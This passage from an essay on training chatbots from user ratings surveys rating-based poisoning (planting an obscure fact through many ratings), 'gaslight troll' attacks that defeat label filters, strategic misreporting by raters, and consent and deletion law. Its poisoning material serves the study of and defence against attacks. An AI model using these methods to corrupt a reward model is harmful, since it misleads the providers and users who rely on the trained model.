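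Attackers are also likely to behave unusually. On a public Meta chatbot in 2022, users rated about 4.5% of the bot's messages, so an account that rated every message would have given ratings at about 22 times the average rate. Many ratings on one obscure subject would also stand out, and the near-duplicate filters that OpenAI and Meta have both used would discard some of them. A patient group could avoid these checks by spreading its ratings over many accounts and varying its requests, and it would then look much like honest users with a shared interest.

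The MIT study shows a weakness in training on user ratings, but it does not show that one person could teach ChatGPT a false fact. Its claim that a single user can alter a model holds only if the provider accepts a hundred or more similar ratings from that user.

### Separating trolls from helpers

Before ChatGPT was released, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users (*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, 2022). Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test.

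Their filters train a model on part of the data and use it to check the labels in the rest. One filter removes individual labels that differ from the model's predictions. Another removes all of a user's labels if too many of them differ. A third combines the two by first removing the users whose labels differ most often, then removing the suspicious labels of those who remain.

| Filter | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with "gaslight trolls" |
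|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter came close to perfect removal for ordinary trolls, because someone who mislabels one message tends to mislabel others. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which describes the chatbot Meta was then running in public, gives the same reason for judging users as well as messages. However, only 54% of the data the combined filter removed was troll data, and when there were no trolls, the filter raised the error from 4% to 5%.

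Gaslight trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and always mark them as safe. Against them, every filter in the table gave worse results than no filter. The checking model had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from, so it had no basis for flagging the trolls' labels as wrong. Someone who uses ratings to plant an obscure fact has the same advantage.

Ratings from users of the real chatbot were less hostile than those in the simulation. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) estimated that 30% of the chatbot's users sent toxic messages or tried to provoke it. Yet much of these users' feedback seemed genuine. Hired judges approved of 80.9% of the replies that these users liked, compared with 76.6% of the replies they left unrated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and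 84.8%.

Removing unreliable users improved the reward model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on hired workers' labels raised it to 88.8%, even though Meta had only about 23,000 of those labels, compared with 94,000 user ratings. Part of that advantage may come from the test, which used hired workers' judgements as the correct answers. Still, for this chatbot, trolls seem to have been a smaller problem than the ordinary unreliability of user ratings.

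*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check users' feedback without predicting the right label. The provider asks each user to choose between answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and gives more weight to users who tend to choose the better model's answer. This would detect careless users and crude trolls, but an attacker could pass by choosing honestly on most subjects and lying about only one. The check could also penalise people whose tastes differ from those of whoever decided which model was better.

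### When it pays to exaggerate

Besides trolls, who want a worse model, some users may overstate their preferences to get a model that is better by their own standards. Economists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting than by telling the truth, whatever everyone else reports.

When a provider averages raters' reports, a rater can pull the result toward their own ideal by exaggerating, so averaging is not strategyproof. Suppose three raters report how cautious a model should be, and their true ideals are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If all three report honestly, the mean is 0.5. The third rater can report 2.1 instead, which moves the mean to exactly 0.9. The first rater could then report −1.9 to bring it back to 0.2, and the two could keep exaggerating indefinitely.

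The median, the middle report, stays at 0.4 whether the third rater reports 0.9 or 2.1. That rater could change it only by reporting less than 0.4, which would move the result further from their ideal. A provider could instead keep the mean but accept only reports between 0 and 1. The third rater could then raise the result to at most 0.53, but would still gain by lying.

A single thumbs-up can't show how strong a preference is, but raters can exaggerate their preferences over many comparisons. Someone who slightly prefers short answers might honestly choose the shorter one 60% of the time, but can make that preference look overwhelming by choosing it every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that in ordinary RLHF, which pools ratings without considering who gave them, a rater with any influence generally gains by overstating a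 preference, and the gain grows with the overstatement. A version in which each rater casts a full vote for one side of every comparison is strategyproof, because a full vote can't be exaggerated, but it discards the information that raters' consistency gives about how much they care.

People can also lie about things that don't matter to them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, restated here with chatbot answers. Ann cares only about brevity and Ben only about sources. Answer $A$ scores 0.5 on both, while $B$ scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. The provider wants the answer with the greatest total benefit.

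| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's true benefit | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true benefit | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Ann's benefit if she pretends to dislike sources | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total the provider then sees | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters report honestly, the provider chooses $A$. When Ann lies, it chooses $B$, which is better for her but worse for the two raters combined. A rater can also gain by lying under a method that maximizes the benefit to the worst-off rater instead of the total.

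Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one dishonest rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad, using an example of the following form. Suppose that ten raters each get a benefit of 0.099 from one answer, for a total of 0.99. An eleventh rater gets nothing from that answer and 0.1 from a second one, which doesn't benefit the others. If the eleventh rater claims to love some feature of the second answer that nobody actually values, and the provider puts the claimed benefit at 0.995, the second answer wins and the true total falls from 0.99 to 0.1. This works because the honest raters' preferences are so mild that one extreme report outweighs all of them. A lone rater has much less power when many people care strongly.

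### What honesty costs

One might hope for a training method that keeps the benefits of RLHF and removes the incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this for every possible set of preferences. If $k$ people give feedback, the policy $\hat\pi$ that a strategyproof method produces satisfies, in the worst case,

$$\frac{W(\hat\pi)}{W(\pi^*)} \le \frac{1}{k}$$

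where $W$ is the raters' average benefit and $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises it. With 100 raters, the method might achieve only 1% of the possible benefit, however many comparisons each person makes.

The proof treats training as an election in which the raters are the voters and the possible answers are the candidates. According to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, a voting rule that can elect at least three candidates and never rewards lying must be a dictatorship, in which one voter always decides. Suppose there are 100 raters and the dictator slightly prefers $A$ to $B$, while the other 99 like $B$ best and get almost no benefit from $A$. The dictator's choice then provides about one hundredth of the benefit that $B$ would.

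Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of the 100 raters has a favourite answer that nobody else wants, but all of them share a second choice they like almost as much. The second choice is the best compromise, but a lottery that follows one rater's first choice never selects it. A strategyproof rule that uses chance can also mix in rules that only choose between two fixed answers, but these don't help if the compromise isn't one of the two.

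The theorem concerns the worst case and allows any combination of preferences. Most groups of raters agree more than they would in that case, so a provider might lose little by using a method that raters could manipulate in theory. But a provider that wants both a guarantee against lying and good results has to assume something about what raters want.

### Using medians to discourage lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues make such an assumption and propose a method based on medians. They assume that answers differ in $d$ known features, such as length or formality, and that rater $i$'s benefit from answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a weighted sum of them:

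$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the amount of feature $j$ in the answer, and $w_{ij}$ is how much the rater likes it (negative for dislike). They also assume that the model can increase or decrease each feature, on average, without affecting the others.

The method estimates each rater's weights from that person's own comparisons and calculates a margin of error. It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

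If the provider knew everyone's reported weights exactly, lying would never help a rater. The best policy would in effect take a majority vote on each feature, increasing it as far as possible if its median weight is positive and decreasing it as far as possible if the median is negative. A rater who likes formality already counts on the positive side, so exaggerating cannot change the sign of the median. Pretending to dislike formality could only turn the median negative, which is the opposite of what the rater wants.

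In practice the estimates contain errors, and these can leave some reason to lie. With high probability, the most that rater $i$ can gain is

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, $\delta$ is the small probability that the bound fails, and $C$ is a constant. The number $\kappa_i$ is larger when the rater's comparisons reveal less about the policies the model might end up with. Four times as many comparisons per rater halve the bound.

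The median also has a cost when everyone is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the loss, compared with the best possible policy, to

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term falls as the number of raters grows, but the second rises. To keep the second term from growing when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make at least four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total. This might suit a small hired team like InstructGPT's, whose members each judged many answers. It suits a chatbot badly, because most users rate little or nothing.

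The first term also depends on a doubtful step in the proof, which treats the median weight of a large group as close to its mean. That is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around the centre, but it can fail when they are lopsided. If 80% of users mildly dislike some piece of information, with a weight of −1, and 20% badly need it, with a weight of +10, the mean is +1.2 and the median is −1. The method would leave the information out, however many honest people took part. The median stops people from exaggerating by ignoring how strongly they feel, so it also ignores strong preferences that are sincere.

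Providers could instead reward honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that encourage people to report their opinions truthfully even when nobody can check the answers, for example by paying people whose answers agree with others'. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes giving truthful workers more influence or pay over time. Payment is practical for hired raters but awkward for millions of users, and paying people to agree could discourage those with minority views from answering honestly.

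Even a strategyproof method works only if people believe it is strategyproof. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), a paper about rules for pairing people up, notes that participants in laboratory experiments sometimes misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy. Chatbot users don't usually know how a provider combines their ratings, so they have little reason to trust the method, but most of them also couldn't work out how to benefit from lying.

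### How training handles honest disagreement

Standard training can go wrong even when raters are honest. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input. This can include a rater's income, mood or interpretation of the instructions.

They prove that a standard reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, as in the earlier example of five people ranking colours. For a set of possible answers $\mathcal{A}$, the Borda count of answer $a$ is

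$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of answers and $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any score to any answer, and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. Providers don't normally compare every pair equally often, so their choice of pairs can also affect the result, just as copies of a weak model can change the order on Chatbot Arena.

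Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. If 80% of users prefer answers without this information and the other 20% badly need it, the Borda count favours leaving it out. If the two kinds of answer also start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy mentions the grants in about one in a million replies. Every rating is honest, but the training data don't show which users are poor or how much the grants matter to them.

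No algorithm could solve this in general, because comparisons alone don't always reveal which answer has the highest average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that standard training ranks answers correctly when hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Ordinary carelessness may therefore do little harm, but differences between groups can still be very harmful. Giving extra weight to intense preferences isn't always safe, because it can also give extremists more influence.

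The Borda count also lets people help their favourite win by falsely ranking its strongest rival last. In the example with colours, red beat blue by 7 pairwise wins to 6, although three of the five people put blue first and red second. If two of those three keep blue first but put red last, red drops to 5 and blue wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that a provider has to account for such manipulation when choosing its incentives, sampling and method of combining preferences.

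Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that at least reveals disagreement. It gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, answer $a$ has a mean score $\mu_a$ and a spread $\sigma_a$, and training minimises

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

for every comparison in which a rater chose $a$ over $b$. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two means into a probability. A wide spread indicates that something the model cannot see is affecting the ratings.

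They tested the idea on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The model wasn't told which criterion each rater had used. When they trained it on only one kind of rating, the visible text accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. When they trained it on both, the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

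The mixture also made the standard reward model more vulnerable to prompts designed to get harmful help out of a chatbot. On these prompts, it scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A version of the researchers' new method reduced this to 13% by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers with conflicting ratings. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without this low-end scoring, the new method did worse than the standard one, preferring the harmful answer 32% of the time.

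Cautious scoring is useful when the conflict is between help and harm. It would be less welcome on a political question, where it would favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes. It could also let a small group of hostile raters lower an answer's score simply by making it look controversial. The model can detect conflicting ratings, but not whether the raters have different needs, have misunderstood the question or are lying.

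## Consent to training: company terms and the law

Before a provider can filter or combine ratings, it needs permission to use the conversations they belong to. Most large chatbot companies use an opt-out default, which lets them train on a user's data unless the user refuses. Even after a user refuses, OpenAI and Anthropic may train on a conversation in which the user rates an answer.

### A rating that overrides a refusal

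ChatGPT's training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", was on by default for individuals on the Free, Plus and Pro plans in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. If people who have turned it off press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, a rule that also appears in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

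OpenAI can't learn from a rating without the rated answer and the turns that led to it, but the rule also covers the turns after that answer.

Someone who turned training off because they talk to ChatGPT about an illness can't use the feedback button to report a bad answer without making the conversation available for training. If they know this, they will probably not give feedback, and the ratings will underrepresent people like them. Otherwise, they may submit feedback without realizing that it releases a conversation they meant to keep out of training.

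The main setting also doesn't cover voice mode or the working environments of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which have separate controls. Even when the main setting is off, OpenAI may use content from sessions under Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, to improve its models. It says this helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. Someone who wants to keep everything out of training has to turn off several settings, avoid Daybreak sessions and never rate an answer.

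### Anthropic's change of 2025

Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic trained on a chat only if the user had opted in, had reported the chat (for example, through the feedback button), or had written something flagged for safety review. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* introduced a training setting for everyone on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users could put off the choice until 8 October, but after that they had to make it to keep using Claude.

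Anthropic keeps users' data for up to five years if they allow training, and for 30 days if they don't. The five-year period also applies to feedback. When someone presses a thumbs button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). Anthropic doesn't combine the feedback with the person's other conversations.

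Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are partly right. Anthropic did ask every existing user, which OpenAI never did when it set its default. But the pop-up had a large black "Accept" button and a small training switch that was already on (The Decoder, *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*), so anyone who clicked "Accept" without looking closely had agreed to training. Anthropic could have asked neutrally by showing two equal buttons with neither selected in advance.

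Anthropic's opt-in rule already had the exception for ratings, since it had never covered chats that users reported through feedback. The newer wording, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, keeps that exception and the one for flagged conversations. The latest revision listed in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, from July 2026, left the training choice in place.

Five years is a long time to keep a rating, since old feedback may reveal little about what people want from a current model. Meta's reward model for its AI characters, for example, became much less accurate on conversations only a month newer than its training data. Anthropic says that longer retention supports model development and safety work. Old conversations could well help it recognise scams or abuse, even if their ratings are out of date.

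### GitHub's new default

On 24 April 2026, GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, changed its default so that it may train on how individuals use Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. GitHub says this data includes the suggestions users accept or modify, their thumbs ratings, the code around the cursor, file names and how they navigate a project. It collects both explicit and implicit feedback, including the kind of acceptance that Cursor turns directly into a reward. GitHub has not said whether it does the same.

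Customers of Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise are exempt. People who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement stayed opted out. GitHub doesn't train on private code just stored on its servers, but it can train on private code that Copilot processes while someone is working. According to TechSpot, few developers are likely to find this distinction comforting.

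GitHub may share the data with Microsoft for AI development unless the user opts out, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). GitHub will not give the data to outside AI companies to train their own models.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | On unless turned off | Must choose; switch was preset to on for existing users | On unless turned off |
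| Business customers | Off unless they opt in | Outside these consumer terms | Exempt |
| Effect of opting out | New conversations stay out | Old and new chats stay out of future training | Collection stops from then on |
| Rating an answer after opting out | Whole conversation may be used | Whole conversation may be used | Not used for training |

GitHub's opt-out covers thumbs ratings, which shows that a company can run a feedback button without the exception that OpenAI and Anthropic make for feedback. GitHub loses some ratings as a result. As a compromise, a company could ask opted-out users, each time they press the button, whether it may train on the conversation or should only count the vote. The count alone could still show that a new version was doing badly.

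### What six privacy policies permit

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, examined how common such terms are at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents by following links from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and by opening an account with each chatbot to find documents that appeared only there. They sorted the provisions by hand into categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

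The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default, including Anthropic, which announced its switch to this default before the study was published. Four appear to train on teenagers' chats, though Google does so only if the teenager opts in. Microsoft excludes chats from users under 18, and Anthropic doesn't accept users that young. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. The companies' main policies often left out important rules, and the researchers needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices.

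The evidence is thinner for some companies than for others. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Their account of Google is inconsistent, since they write that it offers no clear way to opt out but list one in their summary table. The terms have also changed since. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, September 2026) covered opt-outs for six chatbots, including Gemini and Meta AI, all of which still collected conversations to improve their responses.

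A larger limit is that a privacy policy describes what a company permits itself to do, so it may permit training that never happens or omit training that does. King and colleagues looked for explicit statements that a company trains on user feedback and found them only at Anthropic and Google. Their study records feedback as "not specified" for OpenAI and Meta, yet these are two of the best documented cases. OpenAI had announced in early May 2025 that it had used thumbs ratings as a reward for GPT-4o, and Meta's researchers later described training an assistant on heart reactions.

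### Why companies prefer the default

The companies argue that real conversations make better models for everyone. OpenAI says these conversations expose its models to real-world problems. Anthropic says they help it detect harmful content while flagging fewer harmless chats. In a passage that King and colleagues quote, Microsoft says more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references.

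GitHub first trained Copilot on data from Microsoft's employees and reports that users then accepted more of its suggestions in several programming languages. It gives no figures, and users can accept suggestions that have hidden defects. Still, a model plausibly learns something from real programming that it can't learn from finished code, such as which suggestions people correct and how.

GitHub also points out that its approach matches established industry practice, but this is a weak justification because each company can cite the others.

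King and colleagues object that most people keep the default because they rarely change a setting whose effects they can't see. They also say OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", makes refusing sound selfish and leaves out the risks, such as a model repeating personal details from its training data. They want lawmakers to require an opt-in. TechSpot reports that developers responded badly to GitHub's change, especially to having to opt out.

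If most users would not agree to training when asked, their silence is poor evidence of consent. The companies' reply that few people would bother to opt in is reasonable, but it also counts against them for this reason.

### Whose preferences the defaults select

The choice of default also affects what a model learns, because people who refuse may prefer different answers than people who stay. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 individual users, 2,000 of whom care a great deal about privacy. Answer $A$ gives general advice, while answer $B$ contains personal questions meant to tailor the advice. Of the privacy-minded users, 80% prefer $A$, compared with 45% of the others.

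Under an opt-out default, 50% of the privacy-minded users and 5% of the others refuse. Under an opt-in rule, 2% of the privacy-minded users and 10% of the others agree. The table's assumptions are that each person in the data contributes one rating, the model starts out giving both answers equally often, and $\beta$ is again 0.1.

| Rule | Privacy-minded users in the data | Other users in the data | Share preferring A | A's share of answers after training |
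|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts | 2,000 | 8,000 | 52% | 69% |
| In unless they refuse | 1,000 | 7,600 | 49% | 41% |
| Out unless they agree | 40 | 800 | 47% | 21% |

The numbers are invented, and neither rule would distort the result if refusing were unrelated to taste. But the example shows how two things critics of the industry might want can conflict. An opt-in protects privacy-minded people best, but in this example it also produces the model they like least. A provider could correct the imbalance by giving their ratings more weight, but to identify them it would have to collect more of the information they want to keep private.

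Business exemptions can distort the data more. For example, a coding assistant might have equal numbers of individual and business users, with 60% of the individuals preferring short edits and 60% of the business users preferring longer, more careful ones. Feedback from both groups combined would be evenly split. If business users were exempt, 60% of the feedback would favor short edits, and at the same $\beta$, the model would produce short edits 98% of the time. Business customers would then be using a model trained on other people's preferences.

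They have good reasons to accept this. A company's code and documents may be confidential, and the company may have promised its clients to protect them. Washington State University acts on such concerns in its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, which approves only the university's own Business or Enterprise licences for university code. Staff may not use a personal plan for that work unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

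King and colleagues call the result a two-tier system, in which organisations have privacy by default and the public has to ask for it. Individuals also have more influence by default, since their choices train the model unless they object. Businesses can opt in, however. OpenAI lets API customers decide for each project whether to share feedback and test data. They can pick examples that show what they need, while an individual ChatGPT user has no comparable way to choose which unrated chats are used for training.

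### Legal grounds in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Of the six listed in Article 6, consent and legitimate interest matter most for training on chats. Consent must be a free, specific and informed choice that the person makes by a clear action, and the regulation's preamble rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes. Legitimate interest doesn't require the person's agreement, but the company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

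A training setting that is on by default would not count as consent, so providers rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis instead. For users in the UK and the European Economic Area, GitHub lists AI development as a legitimate interest. Wheeler notes that Anthropic's policy cites a legitimate interest in ensuring that AI has a positive effect on society. King and colleagues found that every company in their sample that mentioned the GDPR relied on legitimate interest.

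Under Article 21, a user can object to processing based on legitimate interest, for reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the user's interests. An opt-out switch is easier to use because it requires no reason. Under Article 17, a user can also have data erased, for example when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis, when an objection succeeds, or when the company used the data unlawfully.

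Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for data about health, religion, sexual orientation and other sensitive subjects. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, and the obvious exception for a commercial chatbot is explicit consent. However, people can also reveal sensitive information in conversations about other subjects, as when a request for a recipe reveals a religion or an illness.

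### The Belgian chatbot case

Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), applied these rules to training in November 2026. Users had complained about an app for creating personalised chatbots, which trained its models on their conversations. The authority treated ordinary and sensitive conversation data separately, according to its *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*.

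For ordinary data, the authority accepted the company's legitimate interest because training made the chatbots' replies more coherent and relevant, users could reasonably expect it, and the company had safeguards in place. For sensitive data, the company needed explicit consent and didn't have it. The authority also found that the company had told users too little about using both kinds of data.

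The authority issued a reprimand and gave the company four months to comply. After that, the company must pay €1,000 a day for each of two violations. The company and the complainants had 30 days to appeal. The authority did not announce an order to delete the models.

The decision gives some support to opt-out defaults, because it lets providers train on ordinary chats without asking first. In practice, though, they have to find and remove every passage that reveals something sensitive, or ask for explicit consent. At Meta, hearts were concentrated in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people are especially likely to discuss their health or sexuality. A provider that removed all such conversations would lose much of its feedback, and its model would learn less from the people who use it for comfort.

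This is one national regulator's decision about one app, so others may decide differently. Its reasoning also depends on what users can expect, and it is harder to argue that users could expect a practice when the company reveals little about what it does.

### Contractors who read the chats

Even when a company is allowed to use a conversation, the user may not know who will judge it. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to a 404 Media investigation summarised in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. A filter removes personal information first, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can miss some.

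As with InstructGPT, users supply the requests and hired raters choose between good and bad answers. When someone leaves the training setting on, ChatGPT may learn from a rater's opinion of the exchange instead of the user's own reactions, and the user may not realize this.

When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users about human review, the company did not answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the article was published. King and colleagues found human review disclosed in OpenAI's documents in 2025, though few users would have read that far. Constantin argues that such disclosure may not be enough in Europe, citing a September 2025 judgment by the EU's highest court. The court held that the duty to inform people applies when a company collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. The case did not involve a chatbot, so it remains unclear how much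 a provider must reveal about its raters.

### Laws that require disclosure

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Under the European Commission's template for the summary, providers must state whether they trained on what people typed into their models and whether they used data from their other products.

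From the official form, a reader would learn that a company trains on chats, but not how many ratings it used, which users they came from or how much they counted. The three weights that Han and colleagues published for Meta's heart reactions are more informative about those details.

In the United States, no general federal privacy law governs training on chats. California's Consumer Privacy Act is the strongest state law, and all six companies in the Stanford study have to follow it. It lets Californians find out what data a company has collected about them, correct it and request its deletion. They can also limit certain uses of sensitive information and stop a company from selling their data or sharing it for targeted advertising. But the law gives them no general right to stop a company from training its own models on ordinary chats, so the opt-out settings they are offered depend largely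 on company policy.

A separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since January 2026. They must describe the sources and types of data and disclose whether the datasets include personal information. The law counts fine-tuning as training but has no specific requirement for user ratings, so a developer might cover thumbs-ups and private chats in one broad description. King and colleagues expect the law to have little effect, because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

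China regulates rating work more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers that label data during development to write clear, workable labeling rules, train the labelers and check samples of their work. Providers need consent or another legal ground to train on personal information, and users can ask to see, correct or delete theirs. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee adds that users should have a convenient way to keep their inputs out of training, for example within four clicks of the main screen.

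The labelling rules fit hired raters better than users, because a company can train its contractors and check their work but can't train millions of people before they press a thumbs button. The measures don't specify whether such a click counts as labelling. They also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so official policy can influence what a rater must treat as a good answer.

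### Why deletion does not undo training

Deleting a conversation doesn't change a model already trained on it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days and won't use it to train future models. But the chat remains part of models that have finished training and of training runs already under way.

The reason lies in how training works. At each step, the procedure adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ according to a small batch of data:

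$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g(\theta_t, b_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $g$ is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a user's rating was in batch 500. Deleting the rating from storage does not change $\theta_{501}$. An engineer also cannot simply subtract the adjustment later, because step 501 and every step after it started from weights that the rating had helped to set. The sure way to remove the rating's influence is to retrain without it from a copy of the model saved before step 500.

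A rating's influence also passes from the reward model to the chatbot, whose answers may be used to train its successor. To remove that influence completely, a provider would have to retrain all of these models. Retraining for every request would be extremely expensive, so a provider might collect deletion requests and leave the deleted data out when it trains its next version.

Deleting someone's preference rating gives them back some privacy, but retraining without it can move the model further from what they wanted. In the earlier example, with 73 votes for $A$, 27 for $B$ and $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained model gave $B$ about once in 21,000 replies. If one of the 27 has their rating deleted and the provider retrains the model from the beginning, it gives $B$ only about once in 30,000 replies.

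Regulators disagree about whether the law can require a company to change a trained model. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data as such, which would mean that the right to erasure applies to the training records and the chatbot's output but not to the model itself. But later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's national regulators together, said that each model has to be judged individually, and that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it is insignificant. If a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order the company to erase the data or, in some cases, the model.

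Since 2025, California's privacy law has gone further by recognising that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of producing it. This supports a request about a name or address that a chatbot repeats better than one about a thumbs-up, because a single rating may shift many weights slightly without leaving anything that identifies the person who gave it.

The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms because of how they had used personal data. King and colleagues cite three cases: the photo app Everalbum, the company formerly called Weight Watchers and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. At the time of their study, the commission had not brought a privacy case against a large developer of language models. Deleting a model used by hundreds of millions of people would also be a much harsher remedy, since it would take the service away from users whose data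 the company had handled properly.

### Use and weight

None of these rules lets users decide how much a rating counts. Users can refuse to take part, object or ask for deletion, but they can't require OpenAI to give accuracy more weight than thumbs-ups, or GitHub to learn from their corrections but ignore their hurried acceptances. Consent under the GDPR has to be specific to a purpose, so a company that relied on it might have to ask separately about training and advertising. But improving a model would probably count as one purpose, however the company weighted the feedback.

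The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic behind automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as a decision to refuse them a loan. A change in a chatbot's tone for all users would not normally qualify.

Regulators can find out more than users can. The AI Act requires many providers to keep technical documentation covering their main design choices and what a model is designed to optimise, and to give it to the authorities on request. Chinese authorities can ask a provider to explain its labelling rules and algorithms. An official could use these powers to ask how heavily user approval counts compared with accuracy. The provider doesn't have to tell users, and neither the AI Act nor the Chinese rules entitle users to a different weighting.

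## Attempts to give the public a direct say

The law gives users no say in what counts as a good answer, but three AI companies have asked people directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, invited Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. In 2025 OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with its own published rules, and Meta paid people in five countries to choose between answers written to reflect different values.

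| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants | The researchers, through a survey company | OpenAI | Meta, through a data-labelling company |
| Who wrote the questions | Participants proposed most of the rules; researchers supplied 21 and moderated the rest | OpenAI | Meta, using its own language model, and then the participants |
| Who could reject the result | The researchers and Anthropic | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Meta, and any developer who prefers not to use the data |

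Participants had the most freedom in Anthropic's project, but in none of the three could they vote on the final result.

### Voting on a chatbot's rules

Anthropic already had a training method, Constitutional AI, that could use such a vote. In this method, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and its choices replace some of the preference labels people would otherwise supply. Anthropic calls the list of principles a constitution. Anthropic itself had compiled the one for its Claude models, partly from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

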